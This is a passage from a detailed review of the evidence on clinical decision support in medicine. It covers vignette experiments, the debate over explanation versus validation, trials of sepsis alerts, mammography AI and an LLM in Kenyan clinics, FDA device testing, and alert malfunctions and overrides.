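Vignettes let researchers give clinicians wrong advice on purpose, which would be unethical with real patients. They also know the correct answer and can give every participant the same case. However, a clinician with a vignette has fewer ways to discover that the advice is wrong. In a hospital, they could examine the patient again, order another test, phone a colleague or wait an hour. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), which reports experiments of this kind with physicians, notes that real decisions draw on the patient's history and usually involve more than two options. Its participants weren't told whether the AI had been validated, and may have assumed that it had.

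The share of wrong advice in these experiments is also artificial. It was 12 in 40 for the mammograms and three in six for the physicians in Pakistan. Clinicians who used such a poor tool every day might soon stop trusting it, and they might stop checking the advice of a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases. An hour-long experiment can't show either change, but the clinicians in Toronto said that experience with their own patients would determine whether they kept using a tool.

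Standard vignette studies of wrong recommendations also always give participants some advice to react to, so they don't show how clinicians respond when there is no alert. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, hypothesize that clinicians take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. Suppose a program finds 95% of lung nodules on X-rays and marks nothing on a particular image. The radiologist may then look less carefully and miss one of the remaining 5%, which the hospital will record as the radiologist's error. Karraz and Shahin haven't tested this idea, but it is plausible for any program that gives alerts, including one based on written rules.

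A little evidence comes from real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers did hardly better than chance at telling which physicians' notes came from consultations assisted by a chatbot, so the physicians probably weren't copying its assessments wholesale. The researchers didn't plant errors in the chatbot's output, so the result doesn't show how often physicians would have caught one.

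### Can tested reliability replace an explanation?

Many people believe that clinicians can't responsibly act on advice whose basis they can't review, and American device law contains a version of this idea. The argument is that clinicians are responsible for their patients, so they need good reason to believe that the advice is right for the patient they are treating. On this view, having good reason means being able to check the facts and reasoning behind the advice. An explanation makes that check possible, so a system that can't explain its advice shouldn't guide important decisions.

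*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* argues that clinicians don't need to follow every step of the computation, but do need an explanation that agrees with accepted medical reasoning, as they would from a human colleague. It also cites a review which found that this need depends on the stakes, and that explanations are necessary for high-risk treatment but not for low-risk screening.

Critics of this argument accept that clinicians are responsible for their patients. The philosopher Alex London denies that clinicians must be able to review the reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. Evidence that the drugs help patients justifies these prescriptions.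 London adds that medicine has a long history of treatments that made sense in theory but turned out to be useless or harmful, so a convincing explanation can be weaker evidence than a good test.

Durán and Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), develop this into a general account of when to trust a program. They argue that a person is justified in believing a program's output if the process behind it usually gives correct results. People can gather evidence of this without reading the model, from verification and validation, checks that small changes don't upset the results, the program's past successes and failures, and the expertise that went into building it.

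The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, however. Regulators now require trials in patients before they approve a new drug, and aspirin is the same substance in every hospital. The first Epic sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to the next. London's argument supports only the few systems that have passed thorough tests in conditions like those where doctors will use them.

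Another objection is that explanations don't provide the check their defenders want. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make this case in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). If a heatmap highlights part of a lung, the doctor still has to guess what the network detected there, and will tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The map can then increase the doctor's confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods can help developers audit a whole model, as in the work on COVID-19 X-rays, but would rely on thorough validation to justify using the model on patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly argues that most explanation methods make a system seem more interpretable than it is.

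The counterargument is that a clinician can't tell from a model's average reliability when to depart from its advice. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that a model that performs acceptably on average can still make serious errors about individuals. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor overrides it for 20 of them. If six of those overrides correct an error and the other 14 replace correct advice with a mistake, the doctor ends up right about 90 + 6 − 14 = 82 patients. The doctor improves on the model only if more than half of the overrides correct an error. A doctor who knows only the 90% figure has no way to achieve this and would do best never to override the model, which makes them useless as a safeguard. Durán and Jongsma partly agree. They say that a reliable result is necessary but not sufficient to justify an action, and that the physician still has to consider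 what is desirable for the patient.

The experiments count against the claim that explanations let clinicians check a model's advice. In Jabbour's study, clinicians mostly failed to use heatmaps designed to reveal the model's flaw. Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 didn't make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting its errors. But neither kind of explanation directly records how the model reached its answer, and none of these experiments tested a model simple enough to read in full, as Rudin recommends, or a trace of the rules that fired, as in MYCIN.

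The results also suggest that showing a system is reliable isn't enough, because clinicians don't automatically trust it to the degree its accuracy warrants. The physicians in Goh's trial gained little from a model that outscored them, while the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed many wrong suggestions after seeing ten correct ones. An overall accuracy figure would also hide a fault like the one in Jabbour's pneumonia model, which affected patients aged 80 or over.

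More detailed testing could partly answer the rejoinder. If doctors were warned that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80, they would know when to be sceptical without needing an explanation of how the model works. A certainty score for each patient could serve the same purpose, and both the Toronto clinicians and the future users of the ventilation software wanted one. But such scores were only modestly informative in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, and they would fail when a biased model gives a wrong answer with high certainty.

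The strongest case may be for explanations that give a medical reason. As in Clancey's tetracycline example, a doctor who knows the reason for a rule can tell when to break it, even if the rule is usually right. Heatmaps don't contain medical reasons. An LLM can write such reasons, but the doctor then has to check whether they are true.

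## Trials in patient care

Decision support can give accurate advice without helping patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 hospital patients have sepsis and the software flags 80 of them. Doctors are already treating 50 of those 80, so only 30 alerts give them new information. If they act on a third of these, ten patients get earlier treatment, and if that saves one in ten, the software prevents one death. Software with 80% sensitivity has then changed the outcome for 1% of the patients with sepsis.

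A realistic estimate is that clinicians use such software about one third of the time. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues reviewed this question in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (2022), and Healthcare Economist gives their overall estimate of uptake as 34.2%. Only 12.4% of the studies that otherwise qualified for the review had reported uptake. Tests on stored records can't measure uptake or the share of patients whom earlier treatment would save, so both require a study of real care.

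### The Leeds program in use

De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 on a trial of the Leeds program for abdominal pain, which applied Bayes' rule to counts from past patients. The program diagnosed 91.5% of the 552 patients correctly, compared with 81.2% for the most senior clinician to see each patient. The program also markedly improved the clinicians' own performance during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons performed far fewer unnecessary operations. After the trial closed in August 1972, both outcomes moved back towards their old levels.

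That relapse makes the evidence stronger. If the hospital had just been getting better at treating abdominal pain, the improvement should have lasted, so something about the trial probably caused it, though not necessarily the computer's diagnoses. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that clinicians also benefited from constant feedback and from having to describe each patient in terms a computer could accept.

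A much larger study followed in eight British centres. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients from before the program was introduced with 12,662 from afterwards. More than 250 doctors took part, most of them junior.

| | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
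| Appendix already burst, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decisions that dangerously delayed surgery or otherwise risked the patient's life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Every change except the last was statistically significant. The earlier period had only about 49 deaths, so the fall in mortality could easily be due to chance.

Some of the gain in the first row comes from the scoring. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the first doctor had given no diagnosis for 14.0% of patients before the study, but for only 2.0% during it. Requiring doctors to give a diagnosis would have raised the score even without any advice. The scoring doesn't explain all the improvement, because firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common, and whether an appendix bursts doesn't depend on how the diagnosis is recorded.

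Four of the centres tried to measure the effect of each part of the package. They divided 112 doctors into groups that all used a structured form for recording symptoms and signs. Some groups also had the computer, feedback on their own performance, or both. Accuracy was 45.7% at the start, 56.7% with the form alone, and 64.8% with the form and the computer. With feedback as well, every hospital averaged at least 68%. The form alone accounted for 11 of the 19 points that doctors gained with the form and computer together. The paper reports only that the centres "divided" the doctors, so the keener ones may have ended up with the computers.

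Graham Sutton, whose Scottish tests had found the program less accurate than clinicians, thought the computer deserved little of the credit. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to the feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on those. The program's inventor, de Dombal (1990), partly agreed, writing in *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain* that the benefit was mostly due to "the constant stimulus towards 'doing it right'".

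A later study with 12,506 patients partly supports both positions. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, found that forms with computer advice worked better than forms alone. But forms with a computer teaching package did at least as well as those with computer advice, even though the package gave no advice about individual patients.

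A helpful system can still fall out of routine use. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system on trial in 1987. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, report that only two were still using it routinely after 12 months.

### What randomisation adds

A before-and-after study compares different patients at different times. It can show that care changed after the software arrived, but staff, guidelines and the mix of patients also change. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the advice, so these other changes affect both groups alike. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be whatever the researchers assigned, which may include training and attention as well as advice, as it did in Leeds.

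Researchers can seldom randomise decision support patient by patient. A doctor who sees a warning about one patient will remember it when treating the next, who may be in the control group. Most trials therefore randomise doctors, wards or whole clinics, which makes each patient less informative, because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar care. The number of independent patients to which a trial is equivalent is roughly:

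number of patients ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than patients of different doctors) to 1 (identical). With ten doctors, 100 patients each and ρ of 0.05, a trial of 1,000 patients gives about as much information as 168 independent patients would. Researchers who ignore this will report results that look much more certain than they are.

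### Over a hundred trials of reminders

Many trials have tested written rules. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials covering 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Each trial tested an on-screen tool that prompted doctors to follow a recommendation, for example to vaccinate a patient or order a test. The review doesn't sort the tools into knowledge-based and learned, but two thirds of them used at most one fact about the patient, and it excluded specialised diagnostic systems such as those for imaging, so its evidence is mainly about simple written rules.

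On average, the tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so a typical tool would raise the share to about 45%. Prescribing improved by 4.4 points and documentation by 7.1.

Gains varied widely between trials. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported 62. Kwan and colleagues looked for features that could explain this variation. Gains were 4.8 points larger if doctors had to give a reason for declining the advice, and 4.4 points larger if they could place the order directly from the alert. Trials in children's care had gains 14.7 points larger than the rest, but there were only nine of them. The strongest predictors explained almost none of the variation between trials, so a hospital can't use the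 review to predict whether its own alert will succeed.

Patients' health changed much less than their care. Thirty of the trials reported a yes-or-no clinical result, such as whether a patient reached a target blood pressure or had a bleed. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the result got worse in at least a quarter of these trials.

A gain of this size is to be expected. If 5.8 more patients in every 100 get the recommended care, and that care improves the outcome for one in 20 of them, then about 0.3 more patients in every 100 will benefit. Detecting a rise from 50.0% to 50.3% in the share of patients with good outcomes would take well over 400,000 patients in each group, and more after allowing for similarities between patients of the same doctor. Most trials of decision support are therefore far too small to show whether it helps patients, so finding no significant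 benefit doesn't show that there is none.

An older review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, found a similar gap between care and health by counting successes instead of averaging effects. In trials up to January 2010, care improved in 25 of the 48 that measured it, and patient outcomes improved in 11 of 36. Newer reviews are narrower or unfinished. *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* (Hatton, Quarton and colleagues, 2025) covers only hospital antibiotics, and *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Aksu, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a review of randomised trials.

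### A simple sepsis rule on hospital wards

One randomised trial of a simple rule was large enough to look for an effect on deaths. The SCREEN trial (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) tested a sepsis alert on 43 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used qSOFA, a published score with three items: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It fired when a patient had at least two within 12 hours.

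The trial had a *stepped-wedge* design. At first, the software ran in the background on every ward without showing alerts. Groups of wards then switched the alerts on at intervals, in random order, until all had them. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the software, but patients with alerts come later in the trial, on average, than patients without them.

Critical Care Reviews gives results for 60,055 patients. By day 90, 3.2% of patients with alerts had died in hospital, compared with 3.1% of those without. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

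An invented trial with two wards of equal size shows how both results can be true. A new disease arrives in the second month and doubles the death rate:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 2.0% (no alerts) | 3.4% (alerts) | 3.4% (alerts) |
| Ward B | 2.0% (no alerts) | 4.0% (no alerts) | 3.4% (alerts) |

In the second month, the only one in which the wards differ, the death rate is 15% lower in the ward with alerts. Comparing wards within the same month therefore shows the benefit, whereas the overall death rates, 3.4% with alerts and 2.7% without them, make the alerts look harmful.

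The SCREEN trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and 11.8% of the patients with alerts had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of those without. The adjustment was therefore necessary, but the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic's uneven spread across wards.

Even if the adjusted result is right, the benefit is small. The trial's estimate is one death prevented for every 206 patients screened. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for not discussing whether the statistically significant effect was large enough to matter clinically.

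The alerts changed care modestly. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they couldn't. Lactate testing rose from 10.3% to 14.2%, so most visible alerts still led to neither. After adjustment, some harms were also more common when alerts were visible, including cardiac arrest calls, new dialysis and *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can cause. More treatment could plausibly cause some of these harms, and a trial that measured only how quickly patients got antibiotics would have missed them.

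Software that gives fuller advice may do more. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a stepped-wedge trial of ePNa, which guides doctors through the treatment of pneumonia. Treatment in line with guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and the odds of death within 30 days fell by 38%. That increase of about seven patients in 100 seems too small to explain so large a fall in deaths. Patients also received antibiotics sooner, which may explain part of it, and other changes over the same period may have contributed.

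### TREWS and COMPOSER

The best-known outcome studies of learned sepsis alerts were not randomised. TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University, is a machine learning system that prompts clinicians to evaluate a patient and confirm or dismiss the alert. Roy Adams and colleagues studied it at five sites in 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) summarises their finding that patients had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert.

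The TREWS study compared patients whose clinicians responded differently to the same software. Clinicians who confirm alerts may also be quicker to examine and treat patients in general, and they may have had fewer other patients that day. An alert may also go unconfirmed because the case is unusual and harder to treat. Researchers can adjust for age and severity, but not for everything that leads a clinician to confirm an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, rated the study's overall risk of bias as serious for this kind of reason. The result could mean that TREWS saves lives, or that attentive clinicians save lives and are also more likely to confirm alerts.

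Boussina and colleagues studied their own system, COMPOSER, at two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER is a neural network that alerts nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. It labels a patient "indeterminate" if the data differ too much from its training cases, which reduces false alarms. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts per month, and in over half the cases nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately.

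The study compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The headline result was a fall of 1.9 percentage points in hospital deaths among sepsis patients, equivalent to 22 lives in five months. Most of this drop depends on a forecast:

| | Deaths among sepsis patients |
|---|---|
| Before COMPOSER | 10.3% |
| Forecast for the later period without COMPOSER | 11.4% |
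| Observed with COMPOSER | 9.5% |

The observed death rate was 0.8 points below the earlier one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. The estimate may be right, since the later period ran from December to April and winter patients can be sicker. But every hospital had the software during those months, so nobody could check the estimate against patients treated without it.

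A change in who counted as having sepsis could also have lowered the death rate. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before launch and 7.9 a day afterwards. As in the live tests of the second Epic model, alerts may have prompted some of the orders that define sepsis. If the extra cases were mild, the death rate would have fallen without anyone being saved. The published figures imply about 0.74 sepsis deaths a day before launch and 0.75 afterwards. However, winter may explain the extra patients, and the average severity of illness at the onset of sepsis didn't change, which counts against the extra cases being mild. Deaths among everyone who came to the emergency department would still have been a safer measure. The study did not examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it can't show whether some of them received unnecessary antibiotics.

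Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The evidence that care improved is somewhat stronger. The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. The rate forecast without COMPOSER was almost the same as the earlier rate, so this result hardly depends on the statistical model. The 2026 review rated the study's risk of bias as moderate.

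Randomised trials of learned sepsis alerts exist, but they are small or limited to one centre. Boussina and colleagues cite a trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues with 142 patients, which found lower mortality and shorter stays. They also cite a single-centre trial of the Epic sepsis model, in which patients whose care included the score spent more days alive and out of hospital. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial that randomised groups of patients at one hospital in Thailand. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the control group. The review found significant benefits for patients in two of its three outcome studies. The Thai trial appears to be the exception, because the other two, a study of TREWS and a before-and-after study of a deep learning alert, both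 reported better outcomes.

### Mammograms in Sweden

Kristina Lång and colleagues at Lund University ran a much larger randomised trial in imaging, MASAI, in which 105,934 Swedish women had their screening mammograms read with or without a learned system. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, the system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

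The team reported in 2025 that radiologists with the system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, while doing 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. This is a bigger change than most alerts have achieved. One likely reason is that the advice concerns the decision the radiologist is already making, whereas a sepsis alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is doing something else.

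Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings and include tumours that the earlier screening missed. In the team's 2026 results, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with fewer readings was no worse by this measure. It wasn't designed to show whether fewer women die of breast cancer, which would take many more years.

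MASAI tested a whole workflow, so its result doesn't show what would happen if a hospital kept two radiologists reading every mammogram and gave both the system, or if it let the system dismiss low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Much of the evidence on LLMs still comes from written cases, but Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tried one during real visits. Korom and colleagues described the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda worked with OpenAI on the project, and the software used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It reviewed the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal based on the severity of any problem it found. The clinician could ignore the signal.

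The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the software with colleagues who didn't. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the visits from the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the software. These are relative reductions, so they aren't comparable with the percentage points in the review by Kwan and colleagues.

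The raters could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Software that comments on notes will tend to improve the notes, so a visit may look better even if the patient received the same care. Patients' reports are less prone to this problem. When the clinics followed up with patients, 3.8% of those in the software group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors would be hard to detect with this measure.

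Korom and colleagues also stressed that the clinics had to actively encourage clinicians to use the software. Like the Leeds study, this one therefore tested the software together with management's efforts to get it used. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably give better advice, but clinics would still need to encourage clinicians to use it.

### How few authorised devices reach a trial

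Few learned systems on the market have been tested in trials like these. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results in the trial registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three (0.2% of all the devices) had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

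Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the linked trials. Across all specialties, 28 of the 34 trials mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. The paper's table also classes four of the "prospective" trials as retrospective, so 34 somewhat overstates the number of prospective trials.

In another respect, the count is probably too low. The researchers found trials through registry links in the FDA's summaries of each device, which describe the evidence available at authorisation and so may omit trials that a hospital or university ran years later. They also searched a database of medical papers by device name, but papers don't always use the commercial name. Even if they missed nine out of every ten trials of patient outcomes, only about 2% of devices would have one.

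Not every device needs such a trial. Comparing the software's output with a reference may be an adequate test if it only sharpens an image or measures an organ's size. The case for an outcome trial is strongest when software changes who gets treated. There is no matching count for knowledge-based systems, many of which hospitals write for themselves, so the figure doesn't show that written rules are better tested product by product.

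### Care and outcomes for the two kinds

Alerts from knowledge-based and learned systems have had similar effects on care. Recommended care rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points in the trials that Kwan and colleagues combined, most of which tested simple rules. Learned sepsis alerts raised full sepsis treatment by about 5 points in San Diego and prompt antibiotics by about 8 points in Thailand. Kwan and colleagues expected something like this, arguing in 2020 that even the most effective algorithm would still depend on an alert to a clinician and would have the same limits as other alerts.

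The outcomes of learned alerts and rules can't be compared fairly, though the learned alerts appear to do better. TREWS and COMPOSER aimed to reduce deaths among patients with sepsis, about one in ten of whom die, while many of the rules aimed to improve blood pressure or vaccination, where any benefit takes years. The learned systems' largest reported benefits also come mostly from studies without randomisation. The SCREEN alert, a three-item rule, had an adjusted relative reduction in mortality similar to COMPOSER's (15% and 17%), though SCREEN counted deaths among all ward patients and COMPOSER only among those with sepsis.

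A fair test would randomise wards between a written rule and a learned model for the same condition, with the same staff and the same response to an alert. None of the trials above did this, and Kwan and colleagues' review excluded comparisons between systems. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital that used a rule-based sepsis alert until TREWS replaced it. Introducing TREWS ward by ward, in random order, would have allowed a direct comparison at little extra cost.

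How a hospital introduces a system may matter as much as whether the system is knowledge-based or learned. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) contrasts two learned systems, TREWS and the first Epic sepsis model, and attributes TREWS's better results partly to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. Because both systems are learned, the choice between rules and learning can't explain the difference in results. The article notes, however, that they also differ in their training data, labels and institutional support.

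### Reporting standards for trials

CONSORT-AI, one of two checklists meant to make trials of AI systems easier to interpret, added in 2020 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the algorithm they tested, how they selected its input data and handled poor or missing data, how clinicians used its output, and what errors it made. The version matters because a developer can retrain a model after the trial and sell it under the same name. Developers can also change the written rules in a knowledge-based system, but a reader can compare the old text with the new.

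DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers the stage before a large trial, when a few clinicians first use a system with real patients. Researchers who follow it report how often clinicians used the system and whether they used it as intended. Most of the studies that Kouri and colleagues considered had left out these details. Before anyone spends years on a randomised trial, a small study can show that nurses never see an alert, or that it arrives after the doctor has acted.

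Adams and colleagues had already reported much of this in 1986. Doctors filled in the form for 77.3% of the patients who should have had one. Where the study encouraged them to consult the computer, they ran it themselves for 44.5% of patients, and research assistants ran it for another 29.6%. The researchers later surveyed 100 users. Of the 76 who replied, 30% said the system took too long when they were busy.

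## Observation of systems in use

During a trial, researchers watch a system closely for a few months or years. Hospitals then use it for much longer, while drug codes, treatments, patients and the surrounding software change. Written rules often fail because something else in the computer system has changed. Learned systems can fail that way too, but their advice can also get worse while all the software works as intended, because new patients differ from those in the training data.

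### Rules that stop working unnoticed

Amiodarone, a heart drug, often disturbs the thyroid gland. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and hadn't had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues discovered the fault in February 2013, when one of them was demonstrating the software and the alert failed to appear for several test patients (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016). Staff fixed the rule the next day.

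The failure was hard to spot because it was gradual. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued, and new patients wouldn't have triggered one for a year anyway. To estimate the loss, the researchers fitted a trend to the daily number of alerts in normal periods and extended it over the faulty one. They expected 33,293 alerts and found 23,519.

They then charted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and investigated three more failures:

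| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | Drug code changed | 9,774 missing | Over 3 years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stray conditions in the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Outside drug-classification service failed | 69,592 extra | 19 days |

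These figures are counts of alerts, and one patient can trigger many. Users quickly complained about extra alerts. After the upgrade, for example, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. But nobody complains about an alert that doesn't appear, so the two failures that caused missing alerts lasted far longer.

The lead rule had acquired two extra conditions, on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident. Neither condition had a value to match, so the software always treated both as false. A smoking check in a rule for two-year-olds would have looked wrong to anyone who read it, but nobody had a reason to reread the rule. The log that staff kept by hand showed no edits since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Someone had removed the conditions in 2011, also without recording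 it.

The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at American healthcare organisations. All but two had experienced a malfunction, and 11 reported at least four a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, but only six from reviews of the system's performance. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't give a national rate, and the two who reported no malfunctions may have had some that nobody noticed.

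*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns of malfunction across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the rest of the body, as with many skin creams.

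A rule can also misfire when neither its text nor the software has changed. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025). One of them warns staff when a patient isn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking. A technical team found no error in the alert's logic. The panel of more than thirty experts who reviewed Mayo's alerts was unfamiliar with this one.

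### What overrides show about a rule

Clinicians override most alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, cite a range of 49% to 96%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

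A rule can be good even if it has a high override rate. A doctor may order aspirin for a patient on warfarin because the patient has a new stent, having already considered the risk of bleeding and planned extra blood tests. In that case both the warning and the decision to override it are correct. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons clinicians gave in the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed.

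One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows that an override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. That makes about 62 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 allergy alerts and 686 per 1,000 kidney alerts. The hospital could probably remove many of the allergy alerts, but clinicians needed to pay more attention to the kidney alerts.

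Override rates also depend on who sees the alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted the warning 63% of the time overall, but 96% of the time in emergency care and 43% in rheumatology. They accepted it only 40% of the time when the patient had taken such a drug before, presumably often without trouble.

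Acceptance doesn't prove that an alert was useful either. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers read the records behind 382 medication alerts, nearly half of which doctors had not overridden. They judged only 28 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the proportion of relevant alerts overall was probably higher.

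Irrelevant alerts can also make good ones less effective, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook warnings that could prevent harm. At Mayo, 11 of the 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11 reminded staff to verify the list of drugs a patient takes at home. Staff overrode it 99% of the time because it interrupted doctors who opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Changing when a few such alerts appear could help more than improving the medical content of hundreds of alerts.

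Learned alerts can also cause fatigue, though hospitals can reduce it by showing the alerts less often. Nurses at Duke University's hospitals ignored 86% of alerts from a points-based score that warns of deterioration, and alerts they had declined kept firing for the same patient. One hospital replaced the score with a learned model that has more than 40 inputs, and now displays a red, yellow or green category at shift changes, mainly to the nurse in charge. If nurses there use the new score more, the reason may be when and how it is displayed rather than the learned model behind it.

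### Sepsis alerts and the pandemic

*Dataset shift* is a change in patients, practice or recording that makes new data unlike the training data. COVID-19 caused a sudden one. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first Epic sepsis model as the pandemic arrived. The model flagged 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

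Some of this rise came from cancelled operations, which left fewer healthy patients in hospital. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day added to staff's work. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

The study didn't measure accuracy, so these patients may have been in danger, as the model predicted. Even accurate alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't treat viruses. Many written sepsis rules would probably have fired more often too, because COVID-19, like sepsis, causes fever and fast breathing.

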